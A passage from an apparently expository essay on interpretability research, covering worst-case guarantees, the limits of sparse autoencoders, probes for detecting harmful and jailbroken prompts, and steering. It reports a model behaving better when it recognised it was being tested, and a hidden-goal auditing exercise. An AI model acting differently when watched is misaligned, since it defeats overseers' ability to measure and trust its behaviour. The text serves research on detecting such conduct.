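An auditor could also try to limit the effect of whatever the tool leaves out, without showing that every feature is a direction. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues argue in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) that current tools can't guarantee anything about what they miss. They want guarantees that changing only what a simplified description of the network ignores can't alter a chosen output by more than ε.

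The simplest bound of this kind shows how far current SAEs are from that goal. Let the output of interest be y = w · h, and let ĥ be the SAE's reconstruction of h. Using ĥ instead of h changes y by at most ‖w‖ ‖h − ĥ‖. The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, so the typical length of the error could be up to √0.35, or 59%, of the activation's typical distance from its mean. A bound that allows the error more than half the influence of the whole activation is of little use to an auditor. A tighter bound would require knowing which errors the later layers respond to.

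Greenspan and colleagues hope to get such bounds from renormalisation, a family of methods in physics for describing a system at a coarser scale while keeping track of which details still matter. For example, a larger SAE may split a unit for scientists into separate units for Einstein and Turing, and a theory should establish when an auditor can ignore the finer units. This is still a research programme, and they expect guarantees first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They leave open how much of the physics applies to neural networks.

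In the meantime, they suggest testing whether changes in the supposedly irrelevant directions have little effect. This covers only the changes someone tried, but auditors looking for deception mostly care about rare behaviour that nobody thought to test. Also, the guarantee would be about a chosen output, so auditors would first have to define deception in terms of what the model does.

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that such guarantees are possible. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that models are too complex and messy for researchers to understand enough of them to offer robust guarantees. If he is right, interpretability can't certify that something is absent from a model, even with a theory of linear features. Barez and colleagues are less pessimistic, but they also find it unclear whether current methods can address the most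 important failures that behavioural tests miss.

### Structure that the model doesn't use

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) distinguishes the features of the activations, which describe patterns in a layer's outputs, from the features of the model, which later layers compute with. A method applied to a single layer's activations may find the former and miss the latter.

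For example, suppose two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the next layer adds them to get |x|. The activations are (x, 0) when x is positive and (0, −x) when it is negative. An SAE would learn one unit for positive x and one for negative x. Both units are sparse and easy to interpret, and together they reconstruct the activations perfectly. But the next layer uses only the sum, so the sign of x has no effect on the rest of the network. The feature the network uses is |x|, along the direction (1, 1).

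Optimizing an SAE for sparsity can also produce features at the wrong level of detail. In one of Apollo Research's examples, a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four units will give each combination its own unit, since one active unit is sparser than two. An auditor looking for a "circle" unit would then find none, although the network uses shape. The opposite mistake can occur when three features from each of two groups are active at once. There are then nine active combinations but only six active features, so an SAE would tend to learn the separate features even if the network used the combinations.

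One reply is that researchers can intervene on a candidate feature and see whether the output changes. In the example with |x|, moving the activation along (1, −1) has no effect on the sum, which exposes the problem. This test works well for steering, because a direction that the network ignores won't steer it. Apollo Research answers that finding the right features then depends on information about later layers, as it had argued. It recommends methods that use gradients, weights or the activations of several layers, but doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument against the single-layer approach.

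The objection would stand even if someone proved that linearity, sparsity and superposition all follow from training. In the example, |x| has its own direction and the SAE still misses it. The researcher lacks a theory of how later layers read the activations, and the three assumptions don't provide one.

### Judging a tool by its results

Astronomers used telescopes before they had a good theory of lenses. They could check a telescope by pointing it at a distant building and then walking over to look. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar approach at Google DeepMind. The team gave up trying to completely reverse-engineer networks and now measures progress on "proxy tasks", objective tasks on current models that stand in for a larger safety goal.

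The team's experience with SAEs was one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them and compared designs by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Looking back, it couldn't tell what a lower but nonzero error implied about an SAE's usefulness.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, reported a more informative test in March 2025. They wanted to detect harmful requests, including those with a "jailbreak", which is text meant to get around a model's safety training. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. They then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other data sets, with jailbreaks that didn't appear in training.

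They found that an ordinary linear probe did better on the new prompts than probes that used SAE units. They had expected the opposite, because a probe that uses only a few SAE units should pick up the important concepts, while a linear probe has more freedom to exploit accidental patterns in the training data. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts, which means a random harmful prompt received a higher score than a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. No single SAE unit could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 units did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

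They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. These probes scored lower than probes on the original activations, by the following amounts:

| | Training prompts | New prompts, same data sets | New data sets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAEs | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAEs with further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The SAEs had lost some information about harmful intent, but the loss was hardly noticeable until the prompts changed. An auditor who validates a tool only on familiar data could miss this kind of loss.

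*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, compared the two kinds of probe on a much wider range of data sets. SAE probes sometimes won on individual data sets but did worse on average. Adding them to a combination of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues write that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team found a strong enough alternative to compare them with.

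These results count against SAEs but not against linearity. The near-perfect linear probe shows that harmful intent is linearly decodable at that layer of Gemma, even for unfamiliar jailbreaks. The results contradict the further assumption that a few units of an SAE's dictionary would capture that intent.

The experiment couldn't show why. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, that their SAEs may have missed or distorted the relevant concepts, or that the accidental patterns may have had clear SAE units. Better training might fix the second problem but not the first. Someone deciding whether to keep working on SAEs would need to know which explanation is right, and that requires some theory of what SAEs can recover.

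### Finding concepts nobody had in mind

A comparison on harmful intent may be unfair to SAEs, because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and had labelled examples of it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that most negative results for SAEs concern known concepts, and that SAEs are much better suited to discovering unknown ones.

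In a small example from the harmful-intent experiment, one of the SAE units that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. This led Smith and colleagues to notice that only the harmless data set contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting them. They removed such differences before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. Even here the advantage of using an SAE may be small, since Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to find similar flaws in data sets.

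Google DeepMind also values SAEs for discovery. It cites an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and other researchers tried to uncover it. SAEs helped, but the investigators also had a data set that included some of the suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

Discovery needs little theoretical support, because a researcher can test each candidate after finding it. If an SAE unit is misleading, the researcher wastes an experiment. Theory would be more useful for estimating how many concepts the SAE has missed, which is also the auditor's problem.

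### Steering without a theory

Google DeepMind's main example of pragmatic work is a steering experiment by Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector. The researchers did not have to prove that evaluation awareness has a direction, because they could see that the intervention changed the model's behaviour.

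The meaning of the 8% is harder to establish. Google DeepMind notes that the vector might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doesn't believe this happened but considers it important to check. The same risk appears in the theory of the output layer, where adding a difference such as king minus queen can make a context more royal as well as more male. A derivation that predicted which concepts a steering vector disturbs would therefore be useful even to someone who cares only about results.

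*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes a subtler problem, in which an edit along a direction has exactly the intended effect even though the model doesn't normally use that direction. Suppose a network turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. A researcher suspects that the direction (1, 1, 0) carries x. For x = 1, the activation is (1, 0, 1). Replacing its component along (1, 1, 0) with the component for x = −1 gives (0, −1, 1), and the output becomes −2 + 1 = −1, as the researcher predicted.

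But the output ignores h₁, and h₂ is zero on every ordinary input, so the network normally uses h₃, which the edit left unchanged. The edit worked by making h₂ nonzero. The direction still meets both parts of the definition that Lee and colleagues propose, because it gives a perfect linear readout of x and intervening on it changes the output correctly. This may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output, but it matters a great deal to someone who plans to monitor (1, 1, 0) for signs of trouble, because h₃ could change the output without any change along that direction.

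### What the history of superposition supports

Both sides appeal to the history of SAEs. Greenspan and colleagues present it as an example for the field to follow, because a theoretical hypothesis about superposition led to experiments on toy networks and then to a tool that works on large models. Smith and colleagues think the field has probably invested too much in SAEs.

The two accounts are compatible. The theory of superposition gave researchers a reason to look for more directions than the activation space has dimensions, which neuron-by-neuron analysis would not have found. But the theory didn't establish that a sparsity penalty would recover the right directions. The history is good evidence that theory can suggest tools, but much weaker evidence that the tools it suggests will work.

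Theory has also helped repair tools, though the gains so far are modest. Smith and colleagues count Matryoshka SAEs, which change the training loss and reduce feature absorption, among the more encouraging developments. The theory of alignment across layers led Yang and colleagues to their small improvement in probe accuracy on Gemma 4.

Google DeepMind would welcome such results, since it objects to complicated methods only when simpler ones work as well. The remaining disagreement is over the team's advice to explore an idea for a limited time, often about two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms it. One critic replied that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had tried. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and that part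 of the field should pursue it. It also names superposition as a topic that has stayed relevant across architectures. But it argues that interpretability already has more basic research than it needs, because researchers enjoy doing it.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that comparisons with simple methods select for higher scores rather than understanding. This is a fair criticism of the probe comparisons, which revealed little about why the SAEs failed. It applies less to the pragmatic position as a whole, because Google DeepMind also accepts a correct prediction about an intervention as a proxy task. A theory of linear representations could pass such a test, for example by predicting which linear maps weaken when researchers retrain a model without some of the co-occurrences in its training text.
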